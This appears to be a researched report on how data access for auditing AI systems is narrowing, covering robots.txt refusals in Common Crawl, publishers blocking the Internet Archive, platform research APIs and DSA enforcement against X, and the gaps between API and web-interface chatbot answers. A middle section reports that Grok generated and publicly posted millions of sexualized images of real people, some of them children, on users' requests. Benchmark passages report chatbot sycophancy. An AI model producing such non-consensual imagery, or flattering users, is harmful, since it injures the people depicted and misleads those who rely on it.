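Older Common Crawl releases can still contain pages that CCBot collected before a site barred it, so they can be used to estimate what newer releases will lack. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages from FineWeb-Edu, a subset of Common Crawl automatically filtered for educational value. More than 20% of the sampled text collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred CCBot from those same pages. An auditor using only recent crawls would miss that text, or at least any later version of it.

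The same researchers found that Common Crawl had not become less educational as the refusals spread. The share of FineWeb text that scored high enough for the educational subset averaged 8.3% before 2022 and has averaged 9.7% since. This is evidence against the more dramatic forecasts of decline, although a language model rated how educational each text was, and a text can sound educational and still be wrong.

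### "Consent in Crisis" and later measurements

Much of the debate goes back to *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. They examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three public training datasets: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They mainly measured the share of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) that came from sites with restrictions. Counting tokens matters because one large newspaper can supply more text than thousands of small sites.

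*terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) summarizes the results. In April 2023, almost no tokens came from sites that restricted AI crawlers in robots.txt. A year later, more than 5% of tokens came from such sites, and among the most actively maintained domains the share was more than a quarter. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4 and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

Publishers can use robots.txt to block GPTBot by name and still admit the Internet Archive. Longpre's team was therefore only partly right to warn that robots.txt cannot separate commercial training crawlers from research or archive crawlers, so publishers who react to commercial crawlers also shut out the others. The warning fits Common Crawl much better, because its crawler, CCBot, collects one set of files that universities and AI companies can both download. Publishers have no way to tell CCBot that only universities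 may use a page.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. They counted sites, while Longpre's team counted tokens, so the two sets of figures can't be combined into one trend.

### Which news sites refuse

Two studies from October 2025 compared the robots.txt files of different kinds of news outlets. Steinacker-Olsztyn's team checked 3,369 reputable sites and 710 misinformation sites for rules against 63 AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared outlets by political leaning as well as accuracy.

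| News sites | What they bar in robots.txt | Share | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable | At least one AI crawler | 60.0% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| Misinformation | At least one AI crawler | 9.1% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| Politically neutral | GPTBot | 58.0% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Left-leaning | GPTBot | 19.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Right-leaning | GPTBot | 4.1% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |

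The first two rows exclude sites without a valid robots.txt file, which are more common among misinformation sites. When all working sites are included, the shares are 57.8% and 6.7%, a slightly wider gap in relative terms.

The studies agree, but they are not fully independent because both took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The credibility and political patterns also overlap, because Steinacker-Olsztyn's team included only centrist, mildly partisan and pro-science outlets in its reputable group. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the political pattern with a second measure, based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared a site's links on Twitter. Refusals were again most common near the center and less common toward both ends of the political spectrum.

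Popularity could explain some of the gap between reputable news sites and misinformation sites, but probably not most of it. Reputable outlets tend to be more popular, and popular sites bar more crawlers. But the thousand most visited websites bar GPTBot only about two and a half times as often as the top million do, whereas reputable news sites bar it at least ten times as often as misinformation sites.

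Reputable and misinformation sites differ much less in enforced blocking than in their robots.txt rules. Steinacker-Olsztyn's team requested pages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, and 16.9% of reputable sites refused both names, compared with 9.8% of misinformation sites. Among the sites that refused, nearly half of the reputable ones had announced it in robots.txt, compared with fewer than 2% of the misinformation ones. A study based only on robots.txt will therefore make misinformation sites look more open than they are. Common Crawl might be missing more of them than its robots.txt figures suggest, though the team didn't test the name of its crawler, CCBot.

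### How selective refusal changes the corpus

Suppose a country has 800 reliable news sites and 200 unreliable ones, all publishing the same amount of text. Unreliable sites then supply 20% of the news. Now suppose that 45% of the reliable sites and 5% of the unreliable ones bar CCBot, which is roughly what the robots.txt figures suggest. Common Crawl still collects 440 reliable sites and 190 unreliable ones, and the unreliable share of its news text rises to 190/630, or 30%. If *u* is the true share of unreliable text, and *b* and *c* are the refusal rates of unreliable and reliable sites, the share in the archive is:

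*u*(1 − *b*) / [*u*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *u*)(1 − *c*)]

The share of unreliable news in the archive equals the true share only when *b* and *c* are equal. An auditor who compared a crawl from before the refusals with a later one would see that share grow by half, even though no site had changed how much it published. If the auditor knew the two refusal rates, they could correct the percentage by weighting, but they would still have no text from the 360 missing reliable sites.

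An AI model shares this distortion if its developer trains mainly on recent Common Crawl releases, and the auditor's corpus then describes the training data fairly well. OpenAI, by contrast, has licensing agreements with publishers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, admit OpenAI's crawlers while barring other popular AI crawlers. If such a newspaper also bars CCBot, OpenAI can train on articles that the auditor will never find in Common Crawl. The auditor would then underestimate how much professional journalism the model had learned from, and might trace a fact to a website that copied it from the newspaper. Searches for leaked benchmark questions would also miss any that appeared only on the newspaper's own site.

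The real data changed in the same direction as the calculation. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb's text from highly factual outlets fell, while hyperpartisan right-wing content rose from 19.3% to 24.8% and hyperpartisan left-wing content rose from 18.9% to 22.4%. These percentages are presumably shares of politically rated text rather than of the whole dataset. Publishers' refusals to allow crawling are a plausible cause, but comparing two releases five years apart can't rule out others, such as a change in how much partisan sites publish.

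### The publishers' argument and the evidence for it

Publishers argue that blocking GPTBot achieves little if an AI company can get the same article from an archive. According to Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*, the New York Times told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine offers "unfettered access to Times content", including to AI companies. Robert Hahn, who handles licensing at the Guardian, worried mostly about the Archive's API, because it would give AI companies articles in an orderly form. He considered the Wayback Machine itself "less risky", Pixel Envy reports. USA Today Co. told Knibbs that it blocks all scraping bots and wasn't targeting the Archive in particular.

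Publishers also have a financial motive. They want to sell their back catalogues to AI companies as training data, as The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026) points out, and a free copy weakens their bargaining position. Closing off that copy therefore makes commercial sense even without proof that anyone has used it.

The publishers' central claim is true of Common Crawl, since developers have openly built models on its files, but there is little evidence for it in the Internet Archive's case. As of May 2026, no news publisher had confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company had scraped its articles from the Wayback Machine. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that the Guardian found that the Archive's crawler appeared often in its access logs, but this shows only that the Archive was saving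 pages.

The New York Times made a stronger claim in April. DW's *Digital memory at stake* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that AI companies are using Times content on the Archive in violation of copyright, but identifies no company or incident. DW also reports that, by Graham's account, several companies had at times sent the Archive tens of thousands of requests per second, overloading its servers. DW treats this as proof that bots were taking news articles to train AI. It does show that companies have tried to extract material on a huge scale, but not which pages they took or what they did with them.

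### The replies of the Archive and the EFF

Graham called the publishers' fears "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). The Archive limits how fast visitors can request pages, filters and monitors traffic, and responds to new scraping patterns. Deck and Tameez report that it also restricts bulk downloads and works with Cloudflare to watch for bots. Its terms permit only scholarship and research. These measures should make mass copying harder, but the Archive hasn't said how much scraping they stop. "Unfounded" seems too strong, because automated requests have overwhelmed the Archive's own servers.

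The EFF replies that the Archive doesn't build commercial AI and that publishers are sacrificing the historical record in a fight libraries didn't start. It also argues that copying pages for an archive is fair use, because US courts accepted Google's copying of whole books to build a searchable index. Even if the EFF is right about that, fair use would protect the Archive from a copyright claim over pages it has copied, but wouldn't oblige a newspaper to serve pages to the Archive's crawler.

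The claim in the EFF's title, that blocking the Archive won't stop AI, is probably correct. Developers can buy licences, and some chatbots repeat material that websites had shown only to visitors posing as ordinary browsers. But a publisher may still want to close one route while others stay open, especially if closing it does the publisher little harm. It mainly harms people who need the old pages later.

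### Documented and predicted harms to audits

The documented harm is mostly to Common Crawl. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, and accurate news outlets are overrepresented among the sites that refuse it. A measurable part of its older educational text also comes from sites that now refuse it. The effect on an actual audit's conclusions can still only be inferred.

Publishers' blocks on the Internet Archive are documented, but the harm to AI audits is so far only predicted. The best-known example of what is at risk is a USA Today investigation of US immigration detention, which relied on the Wayback Machine while the paper's owner was blocking it. The investigation shows the Archive's value, but the reporters used old pages from a government agency's site, which a newspaper's robots.txt does not affect.

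The media journalist Martin Fehrensen told DW that it will become much harder to research which terms and moderation rules a platform had at a given time. That will happen if the platforms themselves block the Internet Archive, as Reddit has. Newspaper blocks alone won't cause it, but they do threaten audits that need the original wording of news articles, such as checking whether a chatbot misquoted a story or the newspaper edited it afterwards. Studies that date changes in robots.txt should be less affected, since a crawler can normally fetch that file even from a site that bars it from everything else.

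The Internet Archive's coverage was incomplete even before publishers began blocking it, so auditors could never count on finding a particular page. Its FAQ cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of web pages from 2013 had disappeared a decade later. It also cites an analysis by one of the Archive's data scientists, which found that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of the vanished pages in Pew's sample.

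A publisher's own archive is a poor substitute for an independent one, because the publisher can change it. Fehrensen proposes a clean technical separation between archiving and AI training, followed by a special legal status for web archives. The Guardian's arrangement already does part of this, since the Archive can collect the articles without showing them to the public, but it gives auditors no way to apply to read them.

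## Social platforms close their research tools, and European law orders access

Web archives hold little of what people see on social media, because much of it sits behind a login and every user's feed is different. For years researchers got this material from the platforms, mostly through APIs. In 2023 and 2024, three of the most widely used sources closed to researchers or became expensive. Auditors measuring how much AI-generated content a platform carries now depend on replacements that the platforms control, on scraping, or on a European law that gives researchers a right to data.

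### Three closures

Twitter, now called X, announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to its API. Elon Musk, who had bought the company a few months earlier, said scammers' bots and people manipulating opinion were abusing it. AI scraping was at most one of several motives. Musk didn't give AI training as a reason, although he had said the previous December that he was pausing OpenAI's access to Twitter's data. Money probably mattered too. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe the change as an attempt to profit from researchers, because X steered those it turned away toward paid access.

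Reddit came closest to blaming AI. In April 2023 it said it would charge heavy users of its API, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, argued that Reddit shouldn't give the value of its conversations to the world's largest companies for free. Weeks later Reddit cut off Pushshift for breaking the API's terms. Pushshift had copied most public Reddit posts into an archive for researchers. Reddit later restored access, but only for its moderators. Its worry had some basis, since Meta had trained its OPT language model partly on Pushshift's copy.

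On 14 August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed journalists and researchers which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said its newer tool, the Meta Content Library, offered more complete data. It did not cite AI scraping as a reason for the closure.

The best-known count of affected projects covers only X. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access to data, surveyed researchers for Reuters in September 2023. Respondents reported 30 projects cancelled, 47 stalled and 27 moved to other platforms. Researchers who had lost a project presumably had more reason to answer, so the survey can't show what share of research on X stopped or how much of it concerned AI.

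### What the replacements leave out

Anyone can buy X's "Pro" API tier for $5,000 a month or more, so the data for a six-month study costs at least $30,000. The Meta Content Library is open to researchers at universities and nonprofit organizations, which excludes for-profit newsrooms. Its users analyze most of the data inside a controlled online environment and can't export it.

Even an approved researcher gets much less than an ordinary user sees. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe an audit of Meta's library and TikTok's Research API. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, they ran test accounts and saved every post that appeared in Instagram's Explore and TikTok's For You feeds, along with all the data the platforms sent to the device with it. They then requested the same posts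 through the research tools.

| Loss | Instagram, through the Meta Content Library | TikTok, through the Research API |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 49.35% excluded because the account had too few followers | 17.7–23.3% no longer available within weeks |
| Data fields per post | 136 of 236 missing | 154 of 186 missing |

The missing TikTok posts had often broken the platform's rules, and some had reached millions of views before they disappeared. Political posts disappeared roughly twice as often. The research tools also add new posts up to four days late, so Stories and live streams, which vanish after 24 hours, never reach researchers. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts can use them all.

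For AI auditors, the missing data fields may be as serious a problem as the missing posts. These fields include moderation labels, signs that the platform has pushed a post down in people's feeds, and labels that mark content as AI-generated. Without the AI labels, an auditor can't use these tools to check how consistently a platform labels AI content.

The follower threshold creates a different problem by excluding small accounts. If 20% of the Instagram posts that an auditor can retrieve are AI-generated, the true share in the feed could be anywhere from 10% to 59%, by the same worst-case calculation as for websites that refuse a browser. The share probably does differ between small and large accounts, since someone who mass-produces AI videos can open new accounts faster than they can gain followers.

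These figures come from test accounts in two election periods, and real users with other habits may see a different mix of large and small accounts. But the gap on Instagram is too wide for that difference to matter much. The gap results from a rule Meta chose, and Meta has changed its definition of publicly available content three times since it launched the tool.

Platforms defend such limits on privacy grounds. A person with 80 followers may not expect a post to end up in a searchable research database, even if Instagram has shown it to strangers. Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X sold equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so it can't plausibly be too sensitive for vetted researchers. That argument seems right about X but is weaker against Meta's threshold, although they also point out that an industry sells social media data to corporations. They prefer safeguards on how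 researchers handle the data to excluding the posts, which would protect the person with 80 followers reasonably well and still let researchers count the AI videos.

### Counting the images Grok made

At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced the most widely cited estimate of the scale in January 2026. A few weeks before that, its head had complained in *EU’s X Fine Isn’t A Threat To Free Speech* (Ahmed, 2025) that X had sued researchers who exposed harms on the platform.

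The center took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had produced on X over 11 days. It used an AI tool to pick out the sexualized ones, which included people in underwear or swimwear. Sexualized images made up about 65% of the sample, which scales to roughly 3 million overall. The same method gave an estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children.

Sampling error hardly affects the larger figure. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* images, the 95% margin of error is

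1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which comes to 0.7 percentage points here, or about 30,000 images. The estimate for children is much less precise, because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone would allow anything from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Other errors could easily be larger than the 30,000. If the AI tool mislabeled a net 3% of the sample in one direction, the total would be off by 138,000. The center also didn't look at what users had asked for, so its estimate of 3 million combines altered photographs of real people with images Grok generated from a text description. To estimate how many people Grok undressed without their consent, researchers would need the request and the original photograph for each sampled image.

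With free access to X's public data, auditors could have answered part of this. Many of the requests were public replies, so auditors could have used the API to match each image to its request and to the photograph above it. Only X's internal records contain the images that users deleted or made privately and never posted, and any count of the images that X's filters stopped.

X blocked attempts by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, to get data for a study of non-consensual sexualization, according to Marsh and Seiling (Marsh heads AlgorithmWatch's technical research). On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems. The Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, its register of the largest online services and the steps it has taken against them, showed no outcome by 6 November.

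### What Article 40 gives researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. One of these duties, in Article 40, is to give researchers data. Legislators drafted the part about public data after several platforms had attacked researchers and cut back their own transparency programs, as Verfassungsblog (2025) recounts. Article 40 contains two separate routes:

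| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What is publicly accessible in the service's interface, in real time where technically possible | Internal data that the public can't see |
| Who qualifies | Researchers without commercial interests who can keep the data secure | The same, with further conditions, including affiliation with an institution |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
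| Purpose | Understanding systemic risks in the EU | The same, plus judging the platform's measures against those risks |
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

The second route took longer because it needed detailed rules, which the European Commission published in July 2025 (*Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). A regulator in a member state has to approve each researcher, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*.

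Under either route, the research must concern "systemic risks". The Act's examples include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public security and minors. A study of Grok's images would fit easily. A researcher who wants old Reddit posts to check whether a language model has memorized them would have a harder case to make. A newspaper's reporters could have trouble meeting the condition on commercial interests, even if their audit is as careful as a university's.

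### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found three kinds of breach: deceptive blue checkmarks, an unreliable advertising archive and obstacles to research (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The obstacles to research accounted for €40 million of the fine. That part concerned only Article 40(12), which covers posts anyone could already read on X.

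X had read the rules on who may have data very narrowly. For example, by Marsh and Seiling's account of the decision, X would have rejected an application from a researcher in the United States to collect posts about election interference in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have objected that the researcher wasn't in the EU, that the study looked at how people misuse X rather than how X works, and that it wasn't exclusively about Europe. The Commission rejected all three arguments. Article 40(12) requires that the research help people understand risks in the EU, wherever the researcher lives. Studies of what users post qualify, as do studies that include posts from other countries if the comparison helps.

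The Commission also decided that X can't refuse someone access just because they lack a university post, and that charging for access unlawfully restricts research, particularly when there is no free alternative. Both points matter to independent auditors, many of whom work for small nonprofits or on their own.

X's procedures were as much of a problem as its criteria. For five months after the right took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. Later, three employees worked on applications part-time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply, but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions. The acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7%. That figure has since circulated as X's general acceptance rate, but it may not be typical, because the published decision blacks out most of the other rates.

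The Commission dropped one of the possible breaches it had raised against X, which concerned how long X granted access. X also argues that the Commission's restrictions on seeing and quoting the evidence undermined its defense, and judges will probably have to rule on that, according to *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on ‘rigid’ evidence rules* (Brandstätter and Hirst, 2026).

### Permission to scrape, and the block that remains

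X's terms of service had forbidden researchers to scrape. The Commission decided that such a ban directly contradicts Article 40(12) when applied to eligible researchers. These researchers don't have to ask X before scraping, because waiting for an answer could cause the "undue delay" that the article forbids.

This removes a legal threat but not the technical barrier. X detects scrapers, and a researcher whose program it blocks would have to write to the company, prove that they are eligible and ask it to allow their network address. If X took a month to answer, as it has with applications for data, the 11-day period of the Grok study would be over before the researcher regained access.

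In July 2026, the Commission accepted an action plan in which X promises eligible researchers free access, faster screening, and terms that no longer forbid them to scrape public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

The national regulators' joint board found the plan as a whole insufficient, largely because of how X proposed to audit itself. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must consider when it puts the plan into effect. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that no one has defined the "appropriate volumes of data" that X promised, and that X's commitments don't rule out the kinds of filter they found at Meta and TikTok. They also note that X has agreed only to stop forbidding scraping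 in its contract, which does not oblige it to give scrapers access.

They propose that the auditor compare what the API delivers with what users see, as they did in their own study of Meta and TikTok. That would be a much better test than checking whether X has an application form. It would also require scraping, as their study did, because an auditor who relies only on the API cannot see what it omits.

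The promises came only after a fine. Tech Policy Press' *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, written from the standpoint of the coalition that surveyed researchers in 2023, argues that researchers can't rely on a platform's goodwill and should agree on demands to put to every large platform. The way the free tools ended supports that argument.

### Going to court instead

Researchers can go to court themselves instead of waiting for the Commission to act. On 17 February 2026, an appeal court in Berlin ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, API access without quotas until 30 June so that it could study manipulation around the Hungarian election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) is the winning side's account, written by staff of that group and of the legal nonprofit that supported its case.

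The central dispute was where a researcher may sue. Companies in the EU normally face lawsuits in the country where they are established, which for X and most other large platforms is Ireland, where litigation is expensive. The Berlin court treated the refusal of data as a tort, a civil wrong, which let the group sue at home. It then held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves.

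X also argued that only individuals could be researchers, and that this applicant was an activist organization with political aims. The court rejected both arguments. This should help watchdog groups that audit AI systems, since platforms could raise the same objections to most of them.

The ruling doesn't bind other German courts, and a lower court in Berlin had just decided the opposite on where the group could sue. It was also an emergency order, which courts grant only to applicants who can show that the matter can't wait. The same group had lost an earlier case, about online discourse and elections in Germany, because it took too long to go to court. Urgency is easy to prove for an election because the date is fixed, but a researcher who wants to follow AI-generated content on X over two years would probably have to bring an ordinary lawsuit, and could easily run out of funding before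 it ended.

### Where the cases stand

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision (AFP, 2026, *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine*). Republicans in the US House of Representatives had already called the decision censorship. That description doesn't fit the Act's rules on researchers, which order X to share public posts and don't require it to remove any.

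Meta and TikTok are at an earlier stage. In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that both companies' burdensome procedures often left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data, as PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* reports. The headline overstates the findings, which are accusations the companies can still answer. As of 6 November 2026, the Commission's register listed no fine against either company. On 30 November the Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding, but they cover reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions. The announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, doesn't mention researchers.

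Enforcement has been slow even where it worked. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, and X has until about the middle of January 2027 to carry out its plan. By then, researchers will have waited three years for access that the law already required when the case began. The court could also still annul the decision.

### ChatGPT comes under the Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first AI chatbot to receive this status, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Stanciuc gives the compliance deadline as the end of November, but the Commission gives it as January 2027 in its announcement. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in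 the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

The Act already covered some AI products because they belong to a designated service. AlgorithmWatch is using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect outside researchers to run similar investigations of ChatGPT. With a regulator's approval, researchers could request internal data that auditors can't get directly by questioning ChatGPT, such as data on how it selects and cites its sources or how well OpenAI's measures against election misinformation work.

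It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The figure of 159.1 million counts users of its search function, and many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the rest of the chatbot as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the Commission disagreed, an auditor might have a right to data about ChatGPT's answers on an election when they drew on a web search, but not when they didn't, even though users may not notice the difference.

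The right to public data is also harder to apply to a chatbot, because ChatGPT writes each answer on request and normally shows it only to the person who asked, while a post on X already exists and is visible to everyone. Article 40(12) could let researchers send ChatGPT thousands of questions by program and save the answers, since anyone can ask them one at a time. OpenAI could reply that an answer nobody has requested yet isn't data, and that other people's answers aren't public. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that researchers gain a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which leaves open what that includes. Auditors can probably rely more on Article 40(4) and on the advertisement archive that OpenAI will have to publish.

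On the same day, the Commission designated Reddit, which has 57.2 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large online platform. From January, Reddit will have to give eligible researchers access to its public posts. That could restore part of what they lost with Pushshift, though probably not the posts that users or moderators have deleted since.

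## Auditing chatbots and AI search through the pages the public uses

EU law won't give researchers access to ChatGPT's data until January 2027. Meanwhile, auditors study chatbots mostly by asking them questions and recording the answers. They can do this through the API, which companies built so that programs can send prompts directly to a model, or through the web interface, the page or app that the public uses. The API is faster, but its answers often differ from the ones the public gets.

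### How API answers differ from web answers

Chatbot companies give the model a hidden system prompt with instructions on how to behave, and their products may also search the web, draw on earlier conversations or filter answers. A company can change any of these features, or the model itself, without telling anyone. API customers start without most of these additions and can often request a specific dated version of the model.

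Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared web page and API results for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between March and May 2026, they put about 1,460 questions from nine benchmarks to each system, five times through the web page and five times through the API. The questions tested knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Software opened a new chat for each question and sent the question to the web page and the API within seconds of each other, so an update between the two was unlikely to explain a difference.

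On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the web page, and all seven systems did better through the API. Some tests showed much larger gaps. In the sycophancy test, the model reads a user's account of a conflict, then a version with right and wrong reversed, and a sycophantic model sides with the user both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 points more often on the web page. But GPT 5.3 Instant scored 2.4 points higher on the web page on a test of social bias, so an auditor can't correct API results by subtracting 3.4 points from every score. Rankings also changed, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 beating Haiku by 5.1 points on a reasoning test through the API but losing to it by 0.7 points on the web page.

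Wang's team then tried to make the API behave like the web page. For five systems, they added system prompts that had circulated publicly, but this reduced the average gap (in either direction) only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning didn't reliably help either. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and the companies don't confirm which model answers on the web page, so part of the gap could come from comparing different models. That would matter much less to someone who wants to know what the public sees than to someone studying the models.

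Auditing through the API can also make one model's chat product look worse than it is and the next model's look better. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT's behavior in delusional conversations through the chat interface and the API. GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. With GPT-5 the differences were smaller, and behavior was worse in the chat interface.

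A product can also change while the API stays the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how readily models validated pseudo-science. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. Three months later the API score was 75.0, but 13 of 15 answers on the web scored zero. An auditor who used only the API would have missed what looks like a large improvement for the public.

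API answers can differ from those on the public website, and how much this matters depends on what the audit measures. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, asked ChatGPT and the matching API models 50 health questions, three times each. They measured overlap by dividing the number of items two answers shared by the number of different items in both. For GPT-5.4, the clinical concepts in a web answer and an API answer overlapped by 59%, barely less than the 62% for two answers from the same interface. The cited web pages overlapped by only 10.9%, compared with 17–18% for two answers from the same interface. If two answers each cite five pages, an 11% overlap means that they share one. An API study may therefore give a fair picture of the medical topics ChatGPT raises, but a poor one of the websites it cites.

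Wang's and Pu's teams both turned off memory and personalization, so ordinary users may see larger differences. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted health answers to a user's religious identity and didn't recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism. An API test without that user's history couldn't show whether this happened.

### Obstacles to automating the web interface

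Many chatbots require an account, at least for their better models. Wang's team opened eleven accounts, all on paid plans. Companies can suspend accounts, and have done so to some adversarial testers. Audit results may also be less valid because a new account on a business plan may be treated differently from an old one on the free plan.

Usage limits slow these audits. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 prompts every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a limit, partly to avoid setting off bot detection. At that rate, sending the roughly 7,300 prompts for one system takes six days of running continuously. Seiden's team found that some chatbots' sites block automated use altogether.

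Wang and colleagues warn that platforms' terms may restrict browser automation, even for research. They released their software with guidance that users should comply with the applicable terms, which for some products could mean not using the software at all.

The companies have understandable reasons for such restrictions. Every answer uses computing power, and automated use of a consumer account looks much the same whether it comes from a university or from somebody reselling access. A separate channel for researchers would let a company tell the two apart. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require one for health chatbots, through an API that reproduces what consumers get. Auditors would still have to compare it with the public page occasionally, given how much Meta's and TikTok's research tools left out.

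### The broadcasters' test of news answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had people question chatbots by hand instead of automating the process. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They used 30 questions based on what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster entered every question in a new chat and saved the answer with its links.

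In total, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions without being told which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. An accuracy issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

| Assistant | Answers rated | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
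|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 2,709 | 45% | 31% |

The 45% that news reports tend to repeat includes answers with no links to sources, not only false answers. Missing links were a frequent problem with Gemini, and without Gemini the figure would be about 34%. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, with almost equal rates across the four assistants (18–22%).

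The raters worked for organizations in dispute with AI companies over the use of their content, and they often judged how an assistant had treated their own employer's reporting. Hiding the assistants' names doesn't remove that bias. However, project teams checked every issue a journalist marked as significant, which should have removed many unfair ratings. The EBU and BBC don't describe an equally thorough search for problems the journalists missed.

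No repeat of the study seems to have appeared in 2026. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure at a United Nations event in July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figure describes products from the spring of 2025, when ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o, so it's a poor guide to current ones. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with significant issues had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the 2025 test.

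In the closest newer test, in August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked AI products only about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. An auditor who tested only chatbots would have missed the summaries' worse results.

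### What it costs to collect answers by hand

Copying answers was probably a small part of the broadcasters' work, so automating it would have saved them little time. The design called for 2,760 answers, and at two minutes each, pasting the questions and saving the replies would take 92 hours. Some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer, and even an average of one hour would add up to about 2,700 hours of checking.

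Collecting answers by hand is a bigger problem for audits that repeat their questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its ratings cover 22 questions, and asking each once a day would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot, which would take about 51 hours to copy. Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, which a single round of questions could easily miss.

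Copying answers by hand also limits sample size. Pu's team copied ChatGPT's answers from the page and used 50 questions, while Wang's team automated the work and used nearly 30 times as many. Products can also change while a study is under way. By the time Pu's team tested ChatGPT's new health feature in August 2026, GPT-5.4 was no longer available in ChatGPT, so they could test it only with GPT-5.3. The broadcasters published their study four months after collecting the last answer, and by then ChatGPT's free version had moved to GPT-5.

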